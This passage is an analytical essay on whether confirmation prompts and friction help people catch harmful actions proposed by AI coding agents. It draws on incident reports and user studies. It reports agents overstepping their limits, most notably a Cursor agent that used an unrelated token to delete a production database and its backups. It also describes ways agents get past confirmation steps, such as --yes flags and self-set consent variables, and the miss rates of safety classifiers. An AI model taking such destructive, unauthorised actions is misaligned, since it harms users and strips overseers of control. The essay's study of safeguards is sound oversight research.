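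A pause might also have helped. Grigorev knew that the old state file described the live platform, and he had just put it on the computer himself. With a minute to think, he might have asked which file Terraform was using. Effort alone can stop a mistake in a case like this, because he already had most of the information he needed.

Grigorev discovered the loss when he found the course platform down. He paid for a higher level of Amazon support, which added about 10 percent to his bill. Amazon's engineers found a backup that he couldn't see from his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

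### PocketOS and the missing "type DELETE"

Two months later, another agent deleted a production database without first giving anyone an explanation to consider. The database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

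The agent found an access token for this in an unrelated file. Crane says his company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it also allowed deletions. Deleting the volume, which held the production database, took nine seconds. The deletion also appeared to remove the backups, leaving Crane with a three-month-old copy. When customers arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

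Crane complained that Railway had required no confirmation, not even a "type DELETE" step. But the agent had used Railway's API, an interface through which programs send each other requests, so a "type DELETE" step would have been one more field for the agent to fill in. Crane seems to have seen this difficulty, because he demanded a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. Yet his first example was typing the volume's name. The agent's request already contained the volume's identifier, so repeating it would have been no obstacle.

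Typing makes a person look at the name, but an agent can produce the same characters without anyone seeing them. Railway's command-line tool, like several others, also has a `--yes` option that skips the question. Prisma blocks certain coding agents from resetting a database until the user has consented, but it relies on the agent to ask for that consent, set a variable that records it, and run the command again. The user is therefore consulted only if the agent really asks. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, points out that the error message from a blocked command often includes the option that overrides the block. He works for Prisma and was promoting a version without the reset command, but the error messages he quotes support his point.

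A required string could still catch some errors in an agent's plan if the agent filled it in from the plan instead of copying it from the target. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to its action. If this one was roughly right, though, an API that required the environment's name might have rejected the request, because "staging" wouldn't match a production volume, whereas the word DELETE would have matched in any environment. After a rejection, the agent might have stopped, or looked up the right name and tried again.

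A confirmation step involves a person only if it requires something the agent can't get. Railway's command-line tool can also require a two-factor code, which people usually read from a phone. If the API had required one and the agent had no access to Crane's phone, he would at least have learned that something was happening. He would then have had to approve or refuse a request that identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb" and didn't contain the word "production". There's a good chance he would have refused anyway, because he hadn't asked for anything to be deleted.

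### What Railway changed

Railway recovered the data from disaster backups it keeps elsewhere. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*).

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped, but it applied only to deletions made through its website, and deletions through the API took effect at once. *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) introduced a 48-hour period for restoring deleted volumes. It was meant for people who had selected the wrong environment and for people who hadn't realised they would need the data, so it covered both slips and mistakes. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee tells a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, that the 48 hours apply only to the website.

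After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API. In the company's response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups and will make it clearer how much access each token gives. His list of changes doesn't include a typed confirmation for the API. He explains that customers' scripts have long relied on requests running immediately. A confirmation would presumably have interrupted those scripts too.

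Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) justifies the change by contrasting a person, who hesitates before a bad command, with an agent, which moves on to the next step. That contrast overstates how reliably people hesitate. HTTPie's maintainer and Atlassian's engineers didn't, because the command didn't look bad to them. The 48-hour window doesn't depend on anyone hesitating, but somebody has to notice the loss before it ends. Crane noticed quickly, and says he contacted Railway within ten minutes.

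### How practitioners judge a request

Grigorev and Crane wrote about individual disasters. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how people handle agents' requests in everyday work. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

In the survey, 73.0 percent of respondents said they fully understood what agents do, although almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Much of this understanding comes after the agent has acted. People most often learned what an agent had done by manually reviewing its changes (73.9 percent). That works well for edits to a program, which people can usually reverse, but it comes too late for a permanent deletion. Many people (62.6 percent) also doubted agents' descriptions of what they were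 doing. One interviewee had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another.

Of the survey respondents, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve them by default. Some said they look for particular details, such as the file named in the request (31.8 percent) or the command or title (25.2 percent). Volunteers reported these habits themselves, so careful reading is probably rarer than the figures suggest. A survey like this can't measure how often approvers allow harmful actions.

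Respondents mostly relied on cues about risk. Nearly all (98.1 percent) were more willing to allow actions that only read data, and 82.2 percent were more willing if the agent was working in an isolated environment. 69.2 percent were less willing to allow deletions, and 67.3 percent were less willing if the request didn't fit the task. The next table applies these sensible rules to three of the deletions, as an approver might have seen them at the time.

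| Command | Does the text show a deletion? | Does it fit the task? | Does the environment seem isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prisma migrate diff` | No | Yes | No, the agent was connected to production |
| `terraform destroy` | Yes | Yes | No, production shared the setup |
| `volumeDelete` (PocketOS) | Yes | No | Yes, the agent was working in staging |

Each cue would have raised a doubt about some of these commands and missed at least one. Task fit would have exposed the PocketOS deletion, but it helped reassure Grigorev. Someone who took all three cues seriously would have had a reason to look more closely every time, but would also have had to examine many harmless requests.

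Some bad plans are easy to spot without special knowledge. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's entire C drive. By contrast, `prisma migrate diff` would have looked fine to most people. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should show whether the user can undo an action and how. That would help with deletions that the system recognises as deletions, but a tool that mistook the production database for a scratch copy might well report that nothing important would be lost.

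Even when an approver correctly refuses an agent's command, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, whereas an administrator who cancels her own deletion can also abandon the plan. The interviewee who mentioned the C drive also described turning down several requests from an agent while debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to let people rule out a whole approach as well as a single command.

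## How often do people approve harmful agent actions, and why?

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 percent of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. The survey didn't test whether they would catch a harmful one. Two experiments in 2026 showed people harmful requests and recorded what they did, one with paid testers in a coding environment and one with people who had never worked in software.

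### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

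Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Anthropic also put the same commands through Claude Code's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow from the totals.

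| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 14.6 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2 percent of those it allowed. If testers had been clicking at random, the two rates should have been about equal. So at least some testers were reading, and the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for them too. But that inference is based on only six refusals.

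Anthropic published these figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that people tire of confirming actions but noted that the classifier still let 11 percent of the commands through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The article advises against replacing careful human review with the classifier on high-stakes systems.

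Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests. Without that number, it's hard to say how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, since someone who refused 13.6 percent of all requests would get the same score. It's also unclear how well the result applies to real work. Testers may have approved commands they knew were dangerous because nothing of their own could break, but they may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

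### What the decline over a session can explain

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People are unlikely to forget what a delete command does over a few dozen prompts, so the decline suggests that they were paying less attention. They may also have learned that this agent's requests were usually harmless, or they may have wanted to finish. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, people who saw the command late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

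Reviewers of code written by agents show a similar trend over a longer period. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The drop in comments fits a loss of attention better than well-founded trust in the agents, though some reviewers may have developed such trust. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 percent of respondents admitted becoming less careful about permission requests over time.

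Friction might help with this decline in alertness. The enforced pause that Green and colleagues tested in emergency departments still prevented many wrong-patient orders after two years. But the decline accounts for only a small part of the testers' approvals. If friction had kept every tester as alert as she was at the start, about 179 of the 1,053 would have refused instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved.

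Even the early figure could reflect inattention, because people are already used to accepting dialogs in other software. It could equally mean that most testers read the command and didn't see what was wrong with it. Anthropic reports no measure of what the testers read or understood, so its experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts (its earlier figure was 93 percent) and suspects that many of them click by reflex. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. If three requests in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer would still approve 97 percent of all requests.

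Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, thirteen times the rate for single requests. The same people evidently can say no, and there are several possible reasons they do so more often with plans.

A plan may be easier to judge than a single request because it describes what the agent intends to do, and the user can compare that with what she wanted. An approver who sees only `terraform destroy` has to work out how it relates to her goal. If this is the main reason, single requests should include better information.

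Plans are also much rarer, so people have less chance to form a habit of accepting them. If habit is the reason, the remedy is to ask less often, and rewriting the requests would do little.

Or plans may be wrong more often. A plan contains many choices, any of which the user may dislike, and rejecting it may just be a way to ask for a revision. If 39 percent of plans need changes and 3 percent of commands do, users could be equally careful with both.

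Anthropic could study this using its own records. Experts could grade a sample of plans and commands without knowing what users decided, and Anthropic could then compare how often users rejected the bad plans and the bad commands. Comparing the first permission request of a session with the first plan would also reduce the effect of repetition within a session, though not of habits from earlier ones.

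### Yan's simulated day

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The experiment described every action in ordinary language, so participants didn't have to interpret commands, which can be hard to read. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the user's request, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

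Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model reviewed the actions in advance, let eight run automatically and left ten for the participant to decide, including all seven excess actions. The third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

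| Permission design | Participants | Requests per person | Excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People asked to approve each action were clearly reading the requests, since someone who approved without reading would have treated them all alike. They allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions but only 40.3 percent of the excess ones. Among the excess actions, 88.2 percent of people allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, while 20.6 percent allowed a public post about the trip.

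Fatigue doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. Automated review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, yet participants who had it blocked no more of the excess actions than those who didn't. But the 18-action day took only about ten minutes, so we can't learn much from it about fatigue over a working week.

It is less clear that the approvals were errors. Yan counted an action as excess if the user hadn't asked for it, but a participant who was offered $12 travel insurance may have decided she wanted it. Before the simulated day, participants had said which kinds of action they would never want the assistant to take on its own. In the group with user-written rules, 56 requests matched an earlier "never", and participants approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds once they saw the particular case, while others may have gone along with a helpful-sounding suggestion.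 Yan didn't collect reasons, so we can't tell which.

Participants who wrote their own rules mostly put the decision off, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group's results are the most surprising, because rules seem to let people decide calmly in advance. Of the group's 245 excess actions, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133, so most of the 148 excess actions that ran had a person's approval.

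These participants approved 66.8 percent of the excess requests they saw, against 40.3 percent in the group asked to approve each action. Some of that gap is expected, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so didn't see those requests. But the rule-writing group still blocked 20 percentage points less overall, even counting automatic blocks. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control.

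Partway through the study, Yan stopped assigning people to groups at random and put later recruits in the rules group. Among people recruited before then, the gap was 25 points, although only 16 of them had written rules.

### Two causes that produce the same refusal rate

For a harmful request to fail, the approver has to read it closely enough to take it in, and then has to recognise that it is harmful. Let *a* be the chance that she takes it in and *c* the chance that she recognises the harm if she does. If she always refuses once she has recognised it, then:

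share of harmful requests refused = *a* · *c*

The testers' 13.6 percent refusal rate fits very different values of *a* and *c*. Perhaps 17 percent of them read the command and 80 percent of those understood it, or 80 percent read it and 17 percent of those understood it, or both chances were about 37 percent. Friction mainly raises *a*, the chance of reading, and better information mainly raises *c*, the chance of understanding, so the refusal rate alone isn't enough to choose the right remedy.

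*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the two separately, although it covers finished code rather than permission requests. Its 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks didn't catch. In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

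Participants failed to fix the hidden defect in 43 of 71 cases. The researchers traced how far each of them got:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

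Only the six people in the top row made no extra effort. The 23 who made general checks are harder to classify, because people may rerun an example just to have done a check, or because they want to test the code but don't know what to test. Either way, requiring them to take some extra step before accepting the code would have achieved little, since they were already taking one. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

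The same experiment also suggests that people's attention wandered. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. The comparison is shaky because only six people contributed those 11 cases.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the user approved a prompt that showed the command but not its effect on the files. These counts total 111, so at least six reports must involve both.

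Nobody read anything in the 80 automatic cases, so requiring a typed name or making the prompt clearer could have helped only if it had led the user to leave the prompts on. More friction might instead lead users to turn them off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away, and only three said they read the prompts carefully.

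People can turn the prompts off and still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. This approach may be sensible for work they can reverse.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much each cause matters, researchers would have to vary effort and information independently. They could randomly assign people to one of four versions of a permission request. The first shows the command and requires a single click. The second shows the command but requires the person to type the target's name. The third requires only a click but also states the consequence, such as "This deletes the only copy of the orders database." The fourth requires typing the name and states the consequence.

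The next table gives the refusal rates we would expect if friction raised *a* to 90 percent and the consequence statement raised *c* to 90 percent. Real measures would probably have smaller effects, but the pattern matters more than the size.

| Starting point | Click only | Typing added | Statement added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly inattention (*a* 17%, *c* 80%) | 14% | 72% | 15% | 81% |
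| Mostly misunderstanding (*a* 80%, *c* 17%) | 14% | 15% | 72% | 81% |
| An even mixture (both 37%) | 14% | 33% | 33% | 81% |

If harmful approvals come equally from inattention and misunderstanding, friction and better explanations will each look disappointing alone, and testing only one would underestimate its benefit. Approvers who read a command they can't interpret still approve it, and a good explanation doesn't help those who never look at it.

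Refusal rates alone wouldn't be enough, because a plain statement of consequences may also catch people's attention, and typing may give them time to work out what a command does. The researchers would therefore also need to test comprehension, which they could do by hiding the request right after the decision and asking what it was going to change. Someone who can't remember the target probably didn't read the request. Someone who remembers "sales" but thinks it was a spare copy read the request and misunderstood it. Someone who knew it was the only copy and approved anyway had another reason, perhaps that they didn't care what happened in a test environment.

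Asking these questions after every request would teach participants to read the requests, so researchers should ask them only after the harmful one, without warning. Participants could later see the same command again, with plenty of time and a warning to be careful. The share who still approved it would be an estimate of how many people can't recognise the danger even when they try.

The harmful request would have to be rare and appear at a random point, and the experiment would need similar harmless requests to measure how often people refuse unnecessarily. Researchers would need roughly 530 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 13.6 percent in one group to 20 percent in another. Testing all four versions would take about 2,100 people, twice the number of testers Anthropic hired.

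No 2026 study seems to have done all of this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied the information in four approval interfaces and tested comprehension, but didn't vary effort separately.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly a warning interrupted people. Their 303 participants used AI assistants that an attacker had secretly manipulated, for example to recommend a particular job candidate. Of the participants who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6 percent noticed anything odd. Of those who got an alert that stopped their work when the output was suspicious and made them acknowledge it, 25 percent noticed something. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these percentages are approximate.

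The alert helped much more when people could easily check the output. The share who noticed a problem rose from 9.8 to 50 percent in a web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent in an email task, where checking was harder. This roughly fits the formula if an interruption makes people look but only some can judge what they see. However, the alert appeared only when something was wrong, so it also revealed that there was a problem, which a typed-name confirmation does not do.

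## Can friction that demands thought correct a judgment?

An administrator can type "sales" without thinking about whether anyone still needs the database. Cognitive forcing is friction that requires a person to think about the decision, such as by giving their own answer before seeing the computer's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to take a "diagnostic time-out" or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. If cognitive forcing works, the claim that friction does little against mistakes is too broad.

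### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In an early test of AI advice, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. A simulated AI advised them. It identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time and otherwise suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

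Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion at once with an explanation, and in one version also a note of how confident it was. Three further designs added cognitive forcing:

- People had to decide first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, supposedly while the AI processed the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

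The next table covers the questions on which the AI was wrong, and counts only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Gave a different wrong answer | 27% | 26% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Forcing clearly corrected some judgments. The share of wrong answers other than the AI's barely changed, so people who stopped following the AI mostly got the answer right. But the AI's bad advice lowered the share of right answers by 41 percentage points, and forcing recovered only 19 of them. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first to waiting.

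Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. Since a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly roughly 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without it. An approver who became more sceptical in the same way would refuse harmless requests more often.

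Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average they also liked and trusted them a little less, but those differences were significant only among people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The high scorers also benefited more. Their rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77 to 57 percent, while the low scorers' rate fell from 50 to 37 percent, a drop that could have been chance. Both groups got better at choosing the ingredient to remove, but only the high scorers clearly improved on the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

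Participants could check the AI against the photograph and see the food it had missed, an advantage that many approvers lack. Someone approving `make clean` can think hard about the command and still not know what it will delete. The third design also let people avoid the AI's suggestion by not clicking, but an approver has to see the agent's proposed action to decide on it.

### Later tests with language models

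One argument for having people decide before they see an AI's decision is that it avoids anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. More recent experiments have mostly tried other ways of forcing people to think, with weaker results.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on something close to an agent's plan. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, along with the draft it had produced. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to name an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both,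 and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who named assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the people who just clicked. When the researchers adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of accurate feedback were 55 percent lower for people who named assumptions than for people who just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions question, but a result that changes direction like this is weak support for it. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful.

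Neither question had a right answer, so a participant could name any assumption, true or false, and carry on. Displaying the assumptions may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. If an agent lists "sales is a spare copy" among its assumptions, an approver who believes the same will see nothing to correct.

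A third experiment compared a warning alone with a warning that people had to answer in writing. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them, for example by flattering them or pushing a brand. Without a warning, people followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either other figure.

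The experiment had about 30 people in each group, too few to rule out that writing helped or hurt somewhat. People did benefit from a timely warning about something they might not have noticed, but there was no sign that compulsory writing added to that benefit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly among people low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern in the meal experiment.

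None of these experiments repeats the meal study closely enough to overturn it, but they make it hard to argue that every demand for thought will improve a judgment.

### Typing the suspicious name

Better evidence against the original claim comes from a study of typing in ordinary security dialogs. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people to review online games. The third game appeared to need an update to Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plugin, and a dialog asked for permission to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with an extra "i" and zeros in place of the letter "o", for others.

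The researchers tried a dozen versions of the dialog. In one, people had to type the publisher's name, without pasting it, before they could install. In another, a yellow highlight spread to the name and the Install option stayed disabled for five seconds. A third only showed a small pop-up with a request to look at the publisher. The last column below counts people who installed the fake software and afterwards couldn't pick its publisher from a list.

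| Version of the dialog | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed the fake without recognising its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 44 of 87 (51%) |
| Pop-up asking people to look | 60 of 88 (68%) | 53 of 97 (55%) | 45 of 97 (46%) |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 56 of 94 (60%) | 30 of 96 (31%) | 14 of 96 (15%) |
| Typing the publisher's name | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 8 of 96 (8%) |

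Someone who installs the fake because she thinks it comes from Microsoft makes a mistake, not a slip. Having to type the name roughly halved installations of the fake and hardly affected genuine ones. So retyping can correct a false belief, at least when the text contains evidence against it. A person who types "Miicr0s0ft" has to reproduce the misspelling one letter at a time, but the name "sales" contains no such evidence.

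The highlight with a delay prevented installations about as well as typing did and took much less effort. The pop-up also interrupted people and made them click, but it did little to prevent installations. This suggests that drawing people's eyes to the publisher's name mattered more than how much work they had to do.

Some people noticed the misspelled name and installed the software anyway. Of the 31 people who typed the fake name and went ahead, 23 could identify the publisher afterwards, compared with only nine of those who installed it from the ordinary dialog. Typing had made those 23 aware of the spelling, but they didn't see it as a good enough reason to stop. The other eight had apparently copied the name without taking it in. In earlier trials, people who went ahead despite noticing the odd name often explained that they had antivirus software.

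In a second experiment, a game requested access to every file on the computer. In an ordinary dialog, 41 of 81 people agreed, but only 2 of 28 did when they had to type out the permission. Typing also reduced approval of a harmless request to store a cookie, from 47 of 82 people to 7 of 30, so some of the apparent protection may have come from people giving up. Similarly, extending a delay from five seconds to ten reduced harmless approvals as much as dangerous ones.

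### Does attention to the typed text wear off?

If Raskin is right, people will stop noticing what they type once they have typed it often enough. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in a third experiment by having people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly for two and a half minutes. One field in the dialog showed a useless count of the dialogs dismissed so far. An instruction to press No and finish the study early then replaced the count. Only 14 percent of people with an ordinary dialog followed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with about 73 percent of those who had to type the contents of the field.

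That comparison couldn't show whether attention had declined, because everyone had already seen the dialog many times. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who had seen it only a few times. With ordinary dialogs, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third because of repetition. Repetition made no difference among people who had to type the text or sweep the mouse across it.

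This is evidence against the idea that typing soon becomes automatic. But it covers only a few minutes of an artificial task, and the text people typed changed each time because the count went up. The experiment also measured whether people noticed an instruction, which is easier than judging whether a deletion is safe. *Replication* (Busse, Fahl and colleagues, 2019) reports that typing stayed slow even after long practice, and that the 2014 researchers therefore recommended the mouse sweep instead.

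People in these habituation experiments had almost nothing to lose by ignoring the dialog, so Busse and colleagues ran an online study with 1,236 participants that included a version of the task with money at stake. In that version, people earned small sums for correct answers and lost their whole bonus if they missed a warning. They made fewer wrong choices than people without money at stake, and a first loss made them slightly more careful afterwards. Experiments without consequences, including Anthropic's with the dangerous commands, may therefore make people look more careless than they would be with their own data.

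### What four demands could reveal

No trial seems to have compared different kinds of forcing on requests to approve an agent's actions, so what follows is mostly reasoning about what each kind could do. Suppose again that an agent proposes to delete "sales", and the approver wrongly believes it is a spare copy.

| What she must do | What she would probably do | What could contradict her |
|---|---|---|
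| Wait a minute | Wait | Only something she already knows |
| Write a reason | Write "old spare copy" | Nothing, unless somebody else reads it |
| Predict the effect, which the software checks against a preview | Predict that no program will lose its data | A preview listing three programs that use it |
| Answer a question about the target | Look up when someone last wrote to it | The answer, if she sees why it matters |

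A waiting period might have helped Grigorev because he already had most of the information he needed. In the meal experiment, the people who waited 30 seconds could study the photograph during the wait. An approver who can see only the command would gain much less from the same wait.

Having to write a reason makes a user put her belief into words, and she might realise that she has never checked it. More often, she would probably restate it. The officer in Hawaii could have written "Pacific Command reports an incoming missile", which was what he thought. Writing can also become as routine as clicking. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if it consisted of replies such as "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". A reason is more useful if a colleague with separate information reads it before the action goes ahead,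 but then the colleague provides most of the protection.

A checked prediction is the most promising of the four, because it can show her that she is wrong. HTTPie's maintainer thought he was hiding an empty repository. If GitHub had asked how many stars he expected to lose, he would have answered zero, but the true figure was 54,000. Citibank's employees would have predicted that $7.8 million would leave the bank. In both cases the software could have compared the prediction with the true figure and pointed out the conflict, without relying on anyone to spot it. That matters because people can miss evidence they have produced themselves, as some participants in the coding experiment did, though participants readily noticed faulty code when the checks visibly failed.

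The "what if" question that Ghosh and colleagues tested also asked for a prediction, but nobody checked the answers, so a wrong answer had no effect. The question's poor result is therefore weak evidence against checked predictions, which still need their own trial.

Checked predictions can expose a false belief about what an action will do, but not about whether it is needed. The Hawaii officer would have correctly predicted that phones across the state would display a missile warning. Checked predictions can also miss a false belief about the action's effects if the question is poorly chosen. If the approver has to predict whether "sales" will disappear from the list, she will correctly say yes.

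False alarms could also spoil the check. Suppose three requests in a hundred are harmful, and that predictions conflict with the preview for 80 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones. About one conflict in five would then involve a harmful action, enough to justify stopping to look. But if the software required an exact count of files, and conflicts rose to 40 percent of harmless requests, only about one conflict in 17 would involve a harmful action. People would soon learn to correct their number and continue. A rough prediction, such as "fewer than ten files", would probably work better than a precise one.

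A comprehension question requires the approver to find a fact before she can proceed, such as which environment the database belongs to or when someone last wrote to it. This makes it harder to overlook information already on the screen, but she can still miss what the answer implies or explain it away. Hossain and colleagues measured comprehension among 80 volunteers who reviewed agents' requests, but they used it to compare interfaces and didn't require a right answer before approval.

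Approvers' predictions and answers to comprehension questions have to be checked against a preview drawn from the database or payment system itself, not against the agent's account of its plan. If the agent has mistaken "sales" for a spare copy and supplies the answers, it will mark an approver who makes the same mistake as correct.

Asking the approver to decide first could also help in a way that the meal experiment didn't test. Before the agent starts tidying the server, she could list the databases it may delete. She would then have a stated intention to compare with its requests, and software could flag any request outside the list. If she had listed only "sales-test" and the agent proposed to delete "sales", the mismatch would be as plain as it is in a slip. But the check wouldn't catch her mistake if she had listed "sales" because she thought it was a spare.

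### The version of the claim that survives

The Silverlight dialog shows that confirmation friction can stop some mistakes. The evidence fits the view that effort alone does little against mistakes, but effort directed at the fact in doubt can help if the person understands what the fact means.

The designer therefore has to know which fact will be in doubt. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose an installation dialog partly because only the publisher field could reveal a fake. Someone approving a database deletion can be wrong about more things, including which system the database belongs to, who uses it and whether a backup exists. A question about one of these won't reveal an error about another.

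## What else can catch or limit a mistaken approval?

A designer can put a fact in the request instead of quizzing the approver about it, since she may have it wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set, for a total of 960 decisions.

### One request, four interfaces

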